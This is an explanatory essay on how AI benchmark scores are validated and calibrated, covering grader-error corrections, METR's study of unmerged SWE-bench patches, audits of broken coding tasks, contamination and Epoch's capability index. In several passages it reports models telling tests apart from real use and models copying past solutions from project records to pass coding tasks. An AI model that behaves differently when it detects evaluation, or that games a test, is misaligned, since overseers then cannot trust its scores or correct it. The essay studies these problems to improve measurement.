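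Of these benchmarks, 78% came with a definition of what they measured, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness", so only about 41% had a widely accepted definition. Some 53% came with evidence of construct validity, though this is a generous count because it includes papers whose authors simply argued that their design captured what users wanted. Results were compared with a more realistic setting for 31% of the benchmarks, and only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models. All the figures are approximate, since reviewers who coded the same papers agreed only moderately.

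A benchmark can have accurate answers but poor content validity. The review gives the example of contests that ban calculators, whose problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model could do well on these problems and still fail when the numbers are larger.

### The study of 56 benchmarks

Where no outside record exists, evaluators can check whether benchmarks meant to measure the same thing agree. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) did this with 17 capability and 39 safety benchmarks. They grouped the benchmarks by what the developers said they measured, such as reasoning, knowledge, bias or refusal of harmful requests. They then ran 53 models on up to 1,000 questions from each benchmark and compared the resulting rankings. A correlation of 1 means two benchmarks ranked the models in the same order, 0 means the orders were unrelated,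 and −1 means one order was the reverse of the other.

They first removed eight benchmarks with unreliable rankings. On four, the best models scored barely higher than the middling ones. On the other four, scores depended too much on the format of the answer. One of these required one-word replies, although 52 of its questions had two-word answers, and 47 of the models got all 52 wrong.

Capability benchmarks in the same group agreed fairly well, but safety benchmarks often did not. For refusal, bias and the detection of unsafe content, many of the correlations were near or below zero. A company could therefore reach quite different conclusions about which model refuses best, depending on which refusal benchmark it used.

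The capability benchmarks had the opposite problem, because reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as they agreed with each other. Desai and colleagues checked this on individual questions by holding back some of the results and predicting them in two ways. One prediction gave each model a single ability for both benchmarks in a pair, and the other gave it a separate ability for each. They measured accuracy on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Using separate abilities improved the prediction by 0.016 for two reasoning benchmarks, but by only 0.011 for a reasoning benchmark paired with a knowledge benchmark. By this measure, reasoning and knowledge were no more distinct than the abilities measured by two reasoning benchmarks.

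The method can detect real distinctions. Models that did well at refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on benchmarks of over-refusal, the tendency to turn down harmless requests, and modelling separate abilities improved the prediction by 0.062.

Reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks also tended to rank models similarly when they used an AI model as the judge, whatever they were supposed to measure. When Desai and colleagues separated AI judging from all other scoring, similarity in rankings was predicted by a shared type of scoring but not by a shared subject. When they distinguished three formats, a shared subject did help predict similarity, but only about half as much as a shared format.

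BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that companies report for a new model. In one of its questions, the model is told that Maria and John often go to the gym, and is asked who is strong. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. Either a biased model or one that reasons badly might choose John. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, by 0.15 on average.

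Low agreement does not prove that a benchmark is bad. Desai and colleagues mention the Apgar score for newborns, which adds up five signs that need not correlate. Safety may be a similar bundle of properties, in which case two sound benchmarks could measure different parts of it.

### Why agreement is weaker evidence than an outside record

Suppose that differences between models' scores have three independent causes: the property of interest, an error that two benchmarks share, and an error specific to each benchmark. The table shows two invented pairs of benchmarks.

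| | Property | Shared error | Separate error | Correlation between the two | Correlation of each with a perfect record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good pair | 80% | 0% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Poor pair | 20% | 60% | 20% | 0.80 | 0.45 |

The first three columns are shares of the variance. The correlation between the two benchmarks is the sum of the first two shares, because a shared error makes them agree just as the property does. Each benchmark's correlation with a perfect record is the square root of the property's share alone. The two benchmarks correlate at 0.80 in both rows, so someone who saw only that figure could not tell the good pair from the poor one.

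Zhu (2026), in *One Capability or Many?*, analysed 96 model configurations with scores on the same 12 benchmarks and found an average correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks. The scores correlate partly because newer models tend to be better at everything, much as shoe size correlates with vocabulary among children because both increase with age. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the main factor behind Zhu's scores. When Zhu removed this trend over time, that factor's share of the variation common to the benchmarks fell from 74.5% to about 60%. The trend includes real progress, so it isn't just error, but it can make tests of unrelated skills look like tests of the same skill.

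Fixing a benchmark's known flaws does not necessarily make it a more valid test. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, tested 23 models on four common-sense benchmarks, on a revised version of each designed to fix such flaws, and on eight other tasks that call for common sense. Most of the revisions ranked the models much as the originals had, and were no better at predicting performance on the eight tasks. But those tasks were also short tests scored by the same method, so they were only partly independent of the benchmarks.

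Correlation also can't show whether scores are too high or too low. Uncalibrated radiocarbon dates often put prehistoric sites in the right order while making all of them centuries too young. Similarly, two benchmarks could rank models identically even if both gave scores twice as high as the models' success rate in real work. Correcting those scores requires reference values, which a ranking doesn't provide.

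### Where the comparison with radiocarbon is weak

A tree ring has one calendar age, and people who disagree about it can recount. Many properties measured in AI evaluation are less definite. Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five developers of safety benchmarks for *Between Rigor and Reality*. One, who worked on mental health, said that even psychiatrists struggled to agree on what was harmful. Some of the others saw such disagreement as part of the subject, since ideas about stereotypes, for example, differ between cultures. If experts disagree because their values differ, averaging their verdicts produces a compromise rather than a measurement, however many experts are included.

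The practical approach is to calibrate a measure of something narrower than a general ability. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) distinguishes what evaluators can measure directly, such as accuracy on textbook questions in linear algebra, from abstract properties such as mathematical reasoning. An outside record can establish how many of a model's software changes a project's maintainers would accept. Calibration does not settle whether that number represents "coding ability", which requires a separate argument.

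A second difference is that AI scores, unlike the carbon-14 in tree rings, can change because people try to raise them. Developers train models to score well on prominent benchmarks, and Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, in *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, connect this with Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. A correction published this year could therefore be wrong next year. Models may respond to the benchmark too, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the *International AI Safety Report* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use. Keeping the reference cases secret would help, but then outsiders could not check them as they can check the measurements behind IntCal20, which anyone can download.

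The third difference is probably the most serious. A newly excavated seed took its carbon from the same air as the trees used to build the curve, but a new AI model may have been trained by a method that none of the earlier models shared. Suppose that ten older models all succeed at real tasks 20 percentage points less often than their benchmark scores suggest. Evaluators might subtract 20 points from an eleventh model's score, but if its developer trained it heavily on questions similar to the benchmark's, the true gap could be 40 points. The closest case in radiocarbon is the seashell, which needs its own curve. An archaeologist can recognize a shell, but an outside evaluator often does not know how a new model was trained.

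Desai and colleagues repeated their analysis separately for models from before and after October 2024 and found similar patterns. This is some evidence that the same benchmarks continue to agree as models change, but it does not show that the size of a correction would carry over from older models to newer ones. A better check is to fit the correction to older models, use it to predict the newest models' real results, and measure the error. Evaluators have an advantage here because they can create new reference cases whenever they can afford to, while radiocarbon scientists had to search bogs and riverbeds for old wood.

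### Metrology, psychological testing or consensus

Researchers disagree about where AI evaluation should get its methods, and some look to metrology, the science of measurement. In *Metrology for AI*, Welty, Paritosh and Aroyo (2019) observed that scientists report a mass together with the precision of the scales, whereas AI researchers often compare two systems without asking whether the benchmark is precise enough to detect the difference between them. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argued for traceable calibration, an unbroken chain of comparisons back to a recognised standard. It found that only 38% of the safety benchmarks it reviewed had definitions or measures based on an established framework, a regulation or a social standard.

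Stating the uncertainty of a score is worthwhile, and developers could start now. Traceability is harder because the chain of comparisons has to end in an agreed reference. For mass, that reference is the definition of the kilogram, but harmlessness has nothing comparable. Metrologists know this. In *Accelerating AI Innovation Through Measurement Science*, a NIST post, Keller, Steed and Bergman list as an open question how well tests before deployment predict what happens afterwards.

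Others prefer the methods of psychological testing, which developed without outside records. *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) builds on the work of the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl. A nomological network is a set of predictions about how a property relates to other properties and to things people can observe. If a benchmark measures planning, scores should fall as tasks need more steps, and high scorers should do better on long projects. Each prediction that holds makes it more credible that the benchmark measures planning. This method suits vague properties better than a search for one perfect reference, but it doesn't produce a figure to subtract from a score. If the network consists only of benchmarks, they could also all share the same error.

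Its methods can also give conflicting results. Zhu asked whether four benchmarks based on paid work measured something distinct from the other eight. The four did not form a separate factor, but several factors predicted their scores slightly better than a single index did. *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) proposes combining the two traditions, using metrology for physical quantities such as computing power and psychological methods for behaviour such as scheming. That division is sensible, but it leaves many of the scores that companies and regulators rely on to psychological methods.

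A third view is that scales rest on agreement. In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out that people chose the length of the metre, and that James Watt's horsepower made very different machines comparable. They propose measuring AI on scales based on how many of the world's people could answer a question. On a base-10 scale, a tenth as many people would succeed at each level as at the one below.

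Romero and colleagues are right that units are conventions. Radiocarbon dating uses a half-life known to be wrong. But agreeing on a unit does not make a measurement accurate, and uncalibrated radiocarbon dates could be wrong even when archaeologists agreed on them. Romero and colleagues still need to find out how many people in the world would answer each question correctly, and nobody has tested a sample of the whole world. They start from the results of smaller groups, such as pupils who took international school tests, and ask a language model to estimate the figure for everyone. The estimates were close when they predicted the results of a full sample from part of it, but there is no such check on the world figure. If the estimates are wrong about which questions people find hard, the scale used to measure language models will contain the same error.

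## Correcting an automated grader with expert verdicts

Most AI scores depend on an automated grader, which evaluators can calibrate by comparing its verdicts with those of subject experts. The experts can judge the same outputs by the same rule, so both sets of verdicts concern the same quantity. The comparison corrects the grading but not the choice of tasks.

### Collecting the verdicts

Suppose an AI model has answered 1,200 legal questions, and a second AI model grades every answer as acceptable or not. The evaluators draw 200 answers at random and give them to lawyers, who apply the same written rule as the grader. The sample has to include answers the grader failed, so that the evaluators can estimate how often it rejects good ones. The lawyers can't skip answers they find hard. Song, Kluger and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference*, warn that if an answer's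 chance of getting a verdict depends on what that verdict would have been, every method gives biased results, including a simple average of the experts' verdicts.

The lawyers should not know what the grader decided or which model wrote the answer. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) reports a study in which the labelling form showed the grader's verdict, and acknowledges that this pulled the labels towards it. A grader checked this way looks more accurate than it is, because the labels share some of its errors. Evaluators should also not train the grader on these 200 verdicts. Song and colleagues show that using the same data for training and checking makes the stated uncertainty too small.

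In this invented example, the lawyers' verdicts compare with the grader's as follows:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers accept | 76 | 4 | 80 |
| Lawyers reject | 36 | 84 | 120 |

The grader passes 95% of the good answers (76 of 80) and rejects 70% of the bad ones (84 of 120). These two rates are its sensitivity, *se*, and its specificity, *sp*. On the 1,000 answers that the lawyers did not see, its pass rate, *q*, is 60%.

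### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen faced the same problem in medicine, where the share of people who test positive for a disease differs from the share who have it. They published the adjustment in *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). If *p* is the true success rate, the grader's passes come from two sources. It passes a share *se* of the true successes, and it wrongly passes a share 1 − *sp* of the true failures:

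q = se × p + (1 − sp) × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms in *p* gives q = (se + sp − 1) × p + (1 − sp), and solving for *p* gives the correction:

p = (q + sp − 1) / (se + sp − 1)

In the example, this is (0.60 + 0.70 − 1) / (0.95 + 0.70 − 1), or 0.30 / 0.65, which is 0.46. If 462 of 1,000 answers are good, the grader passes 439 of those and 161 of the 538 bad ones, for a total of 600, which matches the observed pass rate of 0.60.

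The size of the correction depends on the score, much as the correction for a radiocarbon date depends on its age. With this grader, a model with a true success rate of 20% gets a raw score of 43%, while one with a true rate of 95% gets 92%. The raw score is too high when the true rate is below about 86% and too low when it is above that. Raw scores also understate the differences between models, so a true difference of 10 percentage points appears as 6.5.

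The denominator, se + sp − 1, is known as Youden's J and measures how much the grader's verdict depends on the quality of the answer. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that passes good and bad answers equally often, in which case the formula cannot be used. The formula is also unreliable when an error rate is estimated from very few cases. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, an AI grader checked whether films that a model had recommended were in a catalogue. Specificity was estimated from the only three labelled recommendations that were missing from the catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates came out below zero.

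### Carrying the uncertainty through

The corrected score depends on three estimates, and each has its own sampling error. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, combine them in one formula, shown here without a refinement for small samples:

variance of p = [ q(1 − q)/n + (1 − p)² × sp(1 − sp)/m₀ + p² × se(1 − se)/m₁ ] / (se + sp − 1)²

Here n is the number of answers that only the grader judged (1,000), m₀ is the number the lawyers rejected (120) and m₁ is the number they accepted (80). The 95% margin is about 9 points on either side of the corrected score of 46%. The raw score of 60% has a margin of only 3 points, but its range of 57% to 63% is well above the corrected score. When Lee and colleagues simulated a similar grader, ranges drawn around the raw score almost never contained the true rate, while ranges from a refined version of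 the formula contained it about 95% of the time.

Evaluators can also find the margin by repeating the calculation on resampled data, a method called the bootstrap. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used it in a study of reviews of 82 scientific papers, where an AI grader decided whether pairs of items from different reviewers were similar. The grader's sensitivity was 61 out of 70 and its specificity was 91 out of 94. A program redrew the papers and the two error rates 10,000 times, corrected the score each time, and took the range from the spread of the results. The labelled pairs all involved an AI review, but the study also corrected comparisons between two human reviewers. This assumes that the same error rates apply to those comparisons, which the paper describes as plausible but untested.

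### Prediction-powered inference

A newer method, prediction-powered inference, estimates the grader's average error directly instead of using its error rates. It takes the grader's average on many outputs and adds the average difference, expert minus grader, on the labelled sample. In the example, the lawyers accepted 80 of the 200 answers and the grader passed 112, so the average difference is −32/200, or −0.16. Adding this to the grader's average of 0.60 gives a corrected score of 0.44.

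The Rogan-Gladen correction gave 0.46 from the same verdicts. The two differ because the 200 answers happened to be slightly worse than the rest (the grader passed 56% of them, compared with 60% of the others), and the methods use that fact differently. A common refinement, PPI++, starts from the experts' average and gives the grader's results only as much weight as they deserve. These are the results for the example:

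| Method | Estimate | 95% margin, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Grader alone | 60% | ±3.0 |
| Lawyers alone, on 200 answers | 40% | ±6.8 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 46% | ±8.9 |
| Prediction-powered inference | 44% | ±6.5 |
| PPI++ | 42% | ±5.5 |

Rogan-Gladen does worse here than reporting the lawyers' average alone, which is a common result. Under a condition worked out by Lee and colleagues, a grader that recognises successes and failures equally well must be at least 85% accurate on each before the correction can beat the experts' verdicts alone, even if it judges an unlimited number of outputs. None of the seven AI graders they tested on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, was good enough, though a grader did qualify on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. Predicting people's preferences is hard even for strong models. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026)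 reports that GPT-5.2 agreed with the human choice in 68% of about 55,000 comparisons.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) proved in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference is always more precise than Rogan-Gladen if the labelled outputs are a random sample of the outputs being scored. When that condition fails, Rogan-Gladen can be the safer choice. Suppose the evaluators save money by reusing verdicts on an older model that gave good answers only 25% of the time. With the same grader, the average difference on those answers is −0.21, because the grader had more bad answers to pass by mistake. Prediction-powered inference would then reduce the new model's score to 0.39, while Rogan-Gladen would still give 0.46, since it takes only the grader's error rates from the old verdicts.

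*Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) confirmed this advantage in a test where the true success rate was 51%. Rogan-Gladen's average error stayed below 0.7 points as the success rate in the labelled sample varied from 30% to 70%. The paper's own method, which also learns a correction from labelled cases, was off by 14 points when that rate was 30% or 70%.

Evaluators sometimes use earlier results to choose which outputs to label next, for example by concentrating on models that look closely matched. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most prediction-powered methods for AI evaluation assume a sampling plan that does not depend on earlier results, so adaptive labeling needs a method designed for it.

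### When the grader's errors differ between models

The Rogan-Gladen correction stays valid when the success rate changes, but not when the grader's error rates change. This is its most serious weakness, because people mostly use scores to compare models, and a grader may miss one model's mistakes more often than another's.

Suppose models A and B both succeed 50% of the time, and the grader passes 95% of the good answers from each. It rejects 70% of A's bad answers but only 50% of B's, which are more persuasive. The raw scores are 62.5% for A and 72.5% for B, a false lead of 10 points. If the evaluators correct both scores with the error rates they measured on A, they get 50% for A and 65% for B. The correction increases the false lead to 15 points because dividing by J magnifies any error that the formula does not account for.

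*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a real case in which two small models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, answered biology questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro. According to the benchmark's answer key, Gemma was 4.8 points better. The AI grader, Mistral Large, was much worse at judging Gemma's answers, with a J of 0.09 compared with 0.38 for Qwen's, and its raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models increased Gemma's deficit to 33 points, with a 95% range of 19 to 49 points, so the entire range favored the wrong model.

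Using separate labels for each model only partly solved the problem. Rogan-Gladen then gave a range too wide to be useful. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead, but it estimated the lead at 14.9 points, and its range of 5.9 to 23.7 just missed the true value.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each model and reporting the difference between the two values, with its uncertainty. A clear difference rules out a shared correction, as it would have in biology. The lack of a clear difference is weaker evidence that a shared correction is safe. On the mathematics questions, the two models were almost equal and the difference in J was within its margin of error, yet the shared correction still gave Qwen an 8.9-point lead, with a range that excluded zero. Evaluators who want to compare models therefore need expert verdicts on each one, which removes much of the saving that made a reusable correction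 attractive.

### METR's study of merged code

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (March 2026) compared an automated grader with experts on SWE-bench Verified, a prominent benchmark of 500 problems from 12 open-source Python projects. A model receives a description of a problem and the project's code, and writes a change to fix it. The grader is a set of software tests that the model cannot see, taken mostly from the project itself. In a real project, a maintainer would also review the change before merging it into the main code.

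METR recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, which account for 95 of the 500 problems. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5, and decided whether they would merge each one. All but 31 of these changes had passed the tests. The maintainers also reviewed 47 changes that people had written and the projects had merged, without knowing which changes came from AI.

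The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes. METR treated this as the highest merge rate that good work would receive, and divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. The adjusted merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below the benchmark scores, with a standard error of 2.7. Even allowing for the maintainers' inconsistency, they would not have merged about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests.

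Dividing by 0.68 is the Rogan-Gladen correction applied to the maintainers instead of the tests. It assumes that the maintainers have a sensitivity of 0.68 and a specificity of 1, which reduces the formula to q/0.68. Either assumption could be wrong. If the maintainers accepted even 5% of the bad changes, a merge rate of 34% would correspond to a true rate of 46% rather than 50%, so the real gap would be larger than METR's. But METR notes that the maintainers might have recognised some of the human-written changes, which were already part of their projects. Recognition would probably have raised the 68%, making the gap look larger than it is.

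The baseline is also uncertain because it comes from only 47 changes. Its 95% range is roughly 55% to 81%, and METR's error margins don't include this uncertainty. METR's published figures imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the tests and that the maintainers would have merged about 23% before the adjustment. The gap would be about 16 points if the baseline were 55% and about 30 if it were 81%. Without the adjustment, it is 35 points. The evidence that the gap is large is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is 24 points.

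METR also checked the result with a more lenient standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human-written changes met this standard. Under it, the gap was 24 points without any adjustment.

Part of the gap comes from the maintainers' broader criteria rather than errors in the tests. The tests check whether the code works, while maintainers also reject working code that is badly written or ignores the project's conventions. METR also told the maintainers that the changes had passed automated tests, which may have made them more generous, although they knew the same about the human-written changes.

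The evidence that the gap was growing is weak. The adjusted merge rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the benchmark score, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR included only models that were the best available at release, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, and in scikit-learn the trend went the other way.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing mergeable code. Each model had one attempt at a problem, while a human developer would normally revise the code after review, and better instructions might have removed many of the faults. Newer models have since replaced all five, so subtracting 24 points from a current model's score would not be justified.

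### Errors in the tests and in the verdicts

In its main analysis, METR counted every change that failed the tests as a failure, assuming the maintainers would have rejected it too. To check this, it gave the maintainers 31 failed changes covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a change for only one problem. But one case in 27 is consistent with a true rate of up to about 19%, and other evidence suggests that the tests reject good work quite often on the hardest problems.

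*Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's audit of 138 problems that its model o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem. They found serious flaws in the tests or description of 59.4% of the problems, or about 82. In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required details that the description did not specify. One set of tests required a function named get_annotation, so solutions that used another name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that the description never mentioned.

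The 59.4% figure does not apply to the whole benchmark, because OpenAI chose problems that a strong model often failed, and unfair tests are one reason for failing. But the 82 flawed problems are still 16% of the full 500, so a model that wrote a sensible fix for every problem might score only about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

The tests can also be too lenient. *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains that the benchmark runs only the test files that the original developers changed along with their fix, so a solution can pass while breaking something those files do not cover. Stricter tests can catch more of these errors, but they can be wrong too. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) rechecked 90 AI-written changes that had passed the original tests. A stricter set of tests had marked 60 of them wrong and 30 correct.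 Eight of the 60 marked wrong were actually correct. Seven of these had failed because the tests required a detail, such as a name, that nobody had asked for, and the eighth had failed because a test was broken. Three of the 30 marked correct were wrong.

Errors like these matter when evaluators use the labels as a reference. A grader that judged all 90 changes perfectly would appear to have a sensitivity of 90% (27 of 30) and a specificity of 87% (52 of 60). If evaluators used those rates in the Rogan-Gladen correction, they would raise an accurate score from 90% to 100%.

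Human verdicts also vary. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026), two people independently checked 15 changes that had passed a benchmark's tests but been flagged as wrong by an AI audit. One agreed with the audit on 10 of them and the other on 12. Lee and colleagues' formula treats the human verdict as the truth and assumes that people either agree or have a fixed procedure for settling disagreements. Evaluators should therefore choose the procedure in advance, have several experts judge each output, and recalculate the corrected score using each expert's verdicts alone. If the score changes by more than its stated margin of error, that margin is too small.

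### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

After the first audit, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, which it then audited too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that an automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly broken. AI agents investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decisions. This review found 200 broken tasks. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task separately and found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation.

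The two reviews disagreed most about tests that were too lenient. The engineers chose this as the main problem in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. The reviews were not fully independent, because the engineers could look at the automated analysis after forming their own opinion. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had not flagged, so the count leaves out any broken tasks among them.

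*SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a post about a separate audit of the full set, estimates that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. That range is compatible with OpenAI's estimate because OpenAI also counted tasks that were too easy to pass.

The best model scored 80.3% on this benchmark, so if 30% of the tasks are broken, it must have passed some of the broken ones. Lenient tests explain part of this. A model may also happen to meet an unstated requirement, or it may already have the answer. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis had dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

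### Contamination

Contamination means that a model's training data included material from the test. SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed because its problems and solutions come from public projects, and AI companies train models on public code.

OpenAI first suspected contamination when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI's engineers had judged almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named edit_only, which the description did not clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included a remark that a later version of the software had probably introduced the parameter. OpenAI then had another model, GPT-5, question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem for up to 15 turns. All three reproduced details of some problems or their official solutions. Gemini 3 Flash did so when given only a problem's identification number.

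These examples show that the models had seen some of the test material, but they don't measure how much that exposure raised their scores. GPT-5 also had the official solutions while asking the questions and might have given hints. OpenAI used another model to check for this in the strongest cases.

Expert verdicts cannot correct for contamination. If a model has memorised the official fix and reproduces it, the fix is correct, it passes the tests, and any maintainer would accept it. The grader has made no error, so neither Rogan-Gladen nor prediction-powered inference will change the score. The mistake is to assume that the model would do equally well on problems it has not seen, and the remedy is to test it on new ones. Suppose a model solves 80% of the public problems and 60% of a set written after its training. If the two sets are equally difficult, the 20-point difference is an estimate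 of the effect of contamination. For its future tests, OpenAI favours problems that experts write privately.

### Computer-checked proofs

For mathematics, a proof checker provides a reference with almost none of these errors. It gives the same verdict on the same proof every time, and that verdict covers every case of the theorem, whereas software tests try only selected inputs. A model that has memorised a proof will still pass, so contamination remains a problem.

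The verdict covers only the formal statement, though, and a mistranslation of the intended theorem can be hard to notice. In Lean, for example, subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0 if both are natural numbers (whole numbers from 0 upwards). A formal statement that overlooks this may be false when the intended theorem is true, or easy to prove when the intended one is hard. A statement can also contain conditions that nothing satisfies. For instance, a model can prove that every even prime greater than 2 is a perfect square, because there are no such primes.

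The same problem affects programs that come with a proof of correctness. Suppose the only formal requirement for a sorting program is that its output be in ascending order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, because nobody specified that the output must contain the same items as the input. Experts still have to read the formal requirement, although this usually takes far less work than checking the proof.

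Evaluators who use checked proofs to calibrate an AI grader also need written proofs that are certainly wrong, to estimate its specificity. One source is statements that the checker has confirmed to be false, since every written proof of such a statement must contain a mistake. These mistakes may be easier for a grader to detect than a small gap in the proof of a true theorem, so specificity measured this way is probably too high. Evaluators can add harder cases by introducing errors into correct proofs.

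## Putting AI scores on a common scale

Even a perfectly graded score is only the percentage of tasks a model solved in one set. If one model solves 60% of an easy benchmark and another solves 30% of a hard one, you can't tell from the percentages which model is better. Once the best models solve nearly all the tasks in a benchmark, evaluators switch to a harder one, whose scores are not comparable with scores on the old one. To compare models across benchmarks, evaluators need to know how difficult the tasks are. They can estimate difficulty from AI scores, from the time people need to complete the tasks, or from the share of people who would succeed at them.

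### Epoch's combined index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from 41 benchmarks into one number for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method, which comes from educational testing, where examiners compare students who took different exams. A model's expected score on a benchmark is

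score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and a is the benchmark's slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes on either side of that point. In Epoch AI's example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. As capability increases from 140 to 150 on the index, the expected score rises from 39% to 59% on WeirdML and from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI.

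A program estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from a table of scores. Models tested on several benchmarks connect them, much as a timber with overlapping rings connects two others. Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 0.1. Model X scores 88% on the first and 50% on the second, so the second is 20 points harder on the common scale. Model Y was tested only on the first and scored 50%. Model Z was tested only on the second and scored 73%, which puts it 10 points above that benchmark's difficulty. Z is therefore 30 points ahead of Y, although they have no benchmark in common.

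The formula uses C and D only through their difference, so adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty changes no predicted score. The data therefore can't determine where zero is. They can't determine the size of a point either, because doubling every C and D and halving every slope also leaves the predictions unchanged.

Ho and colleagues set the scale's zero and unit by convention, giving WinoGrande, a common-sense benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. Epoch AI now sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 instead. GPT-5 had a capability of 2.65 on the original scale. Temperature scales also use fixed points chosen by convention, but a fixed point such as the melting of ice doesn't depend on the thermometer, whereas the index's fixed points are AI models placed by their benchmark scores.

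The index is therefore like a floating chronology, whose order and spacing may be sound although nothing connects it to calendar years. Setting GPT-5 at 150 does not tie the index to an independent record, just as labelling a tree ring "year 150" would not date it. Epoch AI describes an index value on its own as "an abstract number" and converts it back into expected benchmark scores to make it easier to interpret. Its published 90% range for OpenAI's o1, 140.9 to 143.7, covers only uncertainty about the model's position relative to the two anchors. If developers train new models on questions like those in the benchmarks, the index rises along with the scores.

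A floating chronology is better in one respect, because each ring represents a year, while the spacing on the index depends on the assumed shape of the curve. This matters for claims about the speed of progress. Epoch AI reports that the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning training. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as before October 2025, with a range of 1.3 to 3 times. That estimate relies partly on the same index.

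Such ratios stay the same when the scale's zero or unit changes. If every point counted double, 14 and 6 would become 28 and 12. But the ratios may change with a different curve. On a logistic curve with a slope of 0.1, the steps from 50% to 73% and from 73% to 88% are each 10 points. A curve that approached 100% more slowly might make the second step 15 points, so progress near the top of a benchmark would look faster. The order of the models would change much less.

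The index also reduces each model to a single number, although models have different strengths. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models did better than predicted on GeoBench. Changing the mix of benchmarks could therefore change which company's models score highest.

Comparing two versions of the index is harder still. According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the organisation's work, Anthropic has an internal version with about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. Few results connect the private benchmarks to the public ones, so the internal scores are not directly comparable with Epoch's. The Hohenheim oaks had a similar problem, where a short overlap left the older section 54 years out of place.

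Ho and colleagues did try to connect the index to something outside it, the human working time that METR uses. They fitted a line to about 60% of the models that had both measurements and used the rest as a check. The fit was good, with an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be perfect. In the paper's original units, the rule is

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

For GPT-5, this gives about 181 minutes, between METR's two estimates of 138 and 214. Extending the rule to newer models is riskier. Naam (2026) calculates in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that horizons inferred from the index are 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure for real research tasks. Where the rule holds, the calibration of the index is only as reliable as the time horizons used for it.

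### METR's time horizon

A model's 50% time horizon is the length of task, measured in skilled human working time, that it completes half the time. To find it, METR runs the model on tasks of different lengths and fits a logistic curve to the results. In symbols,

success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

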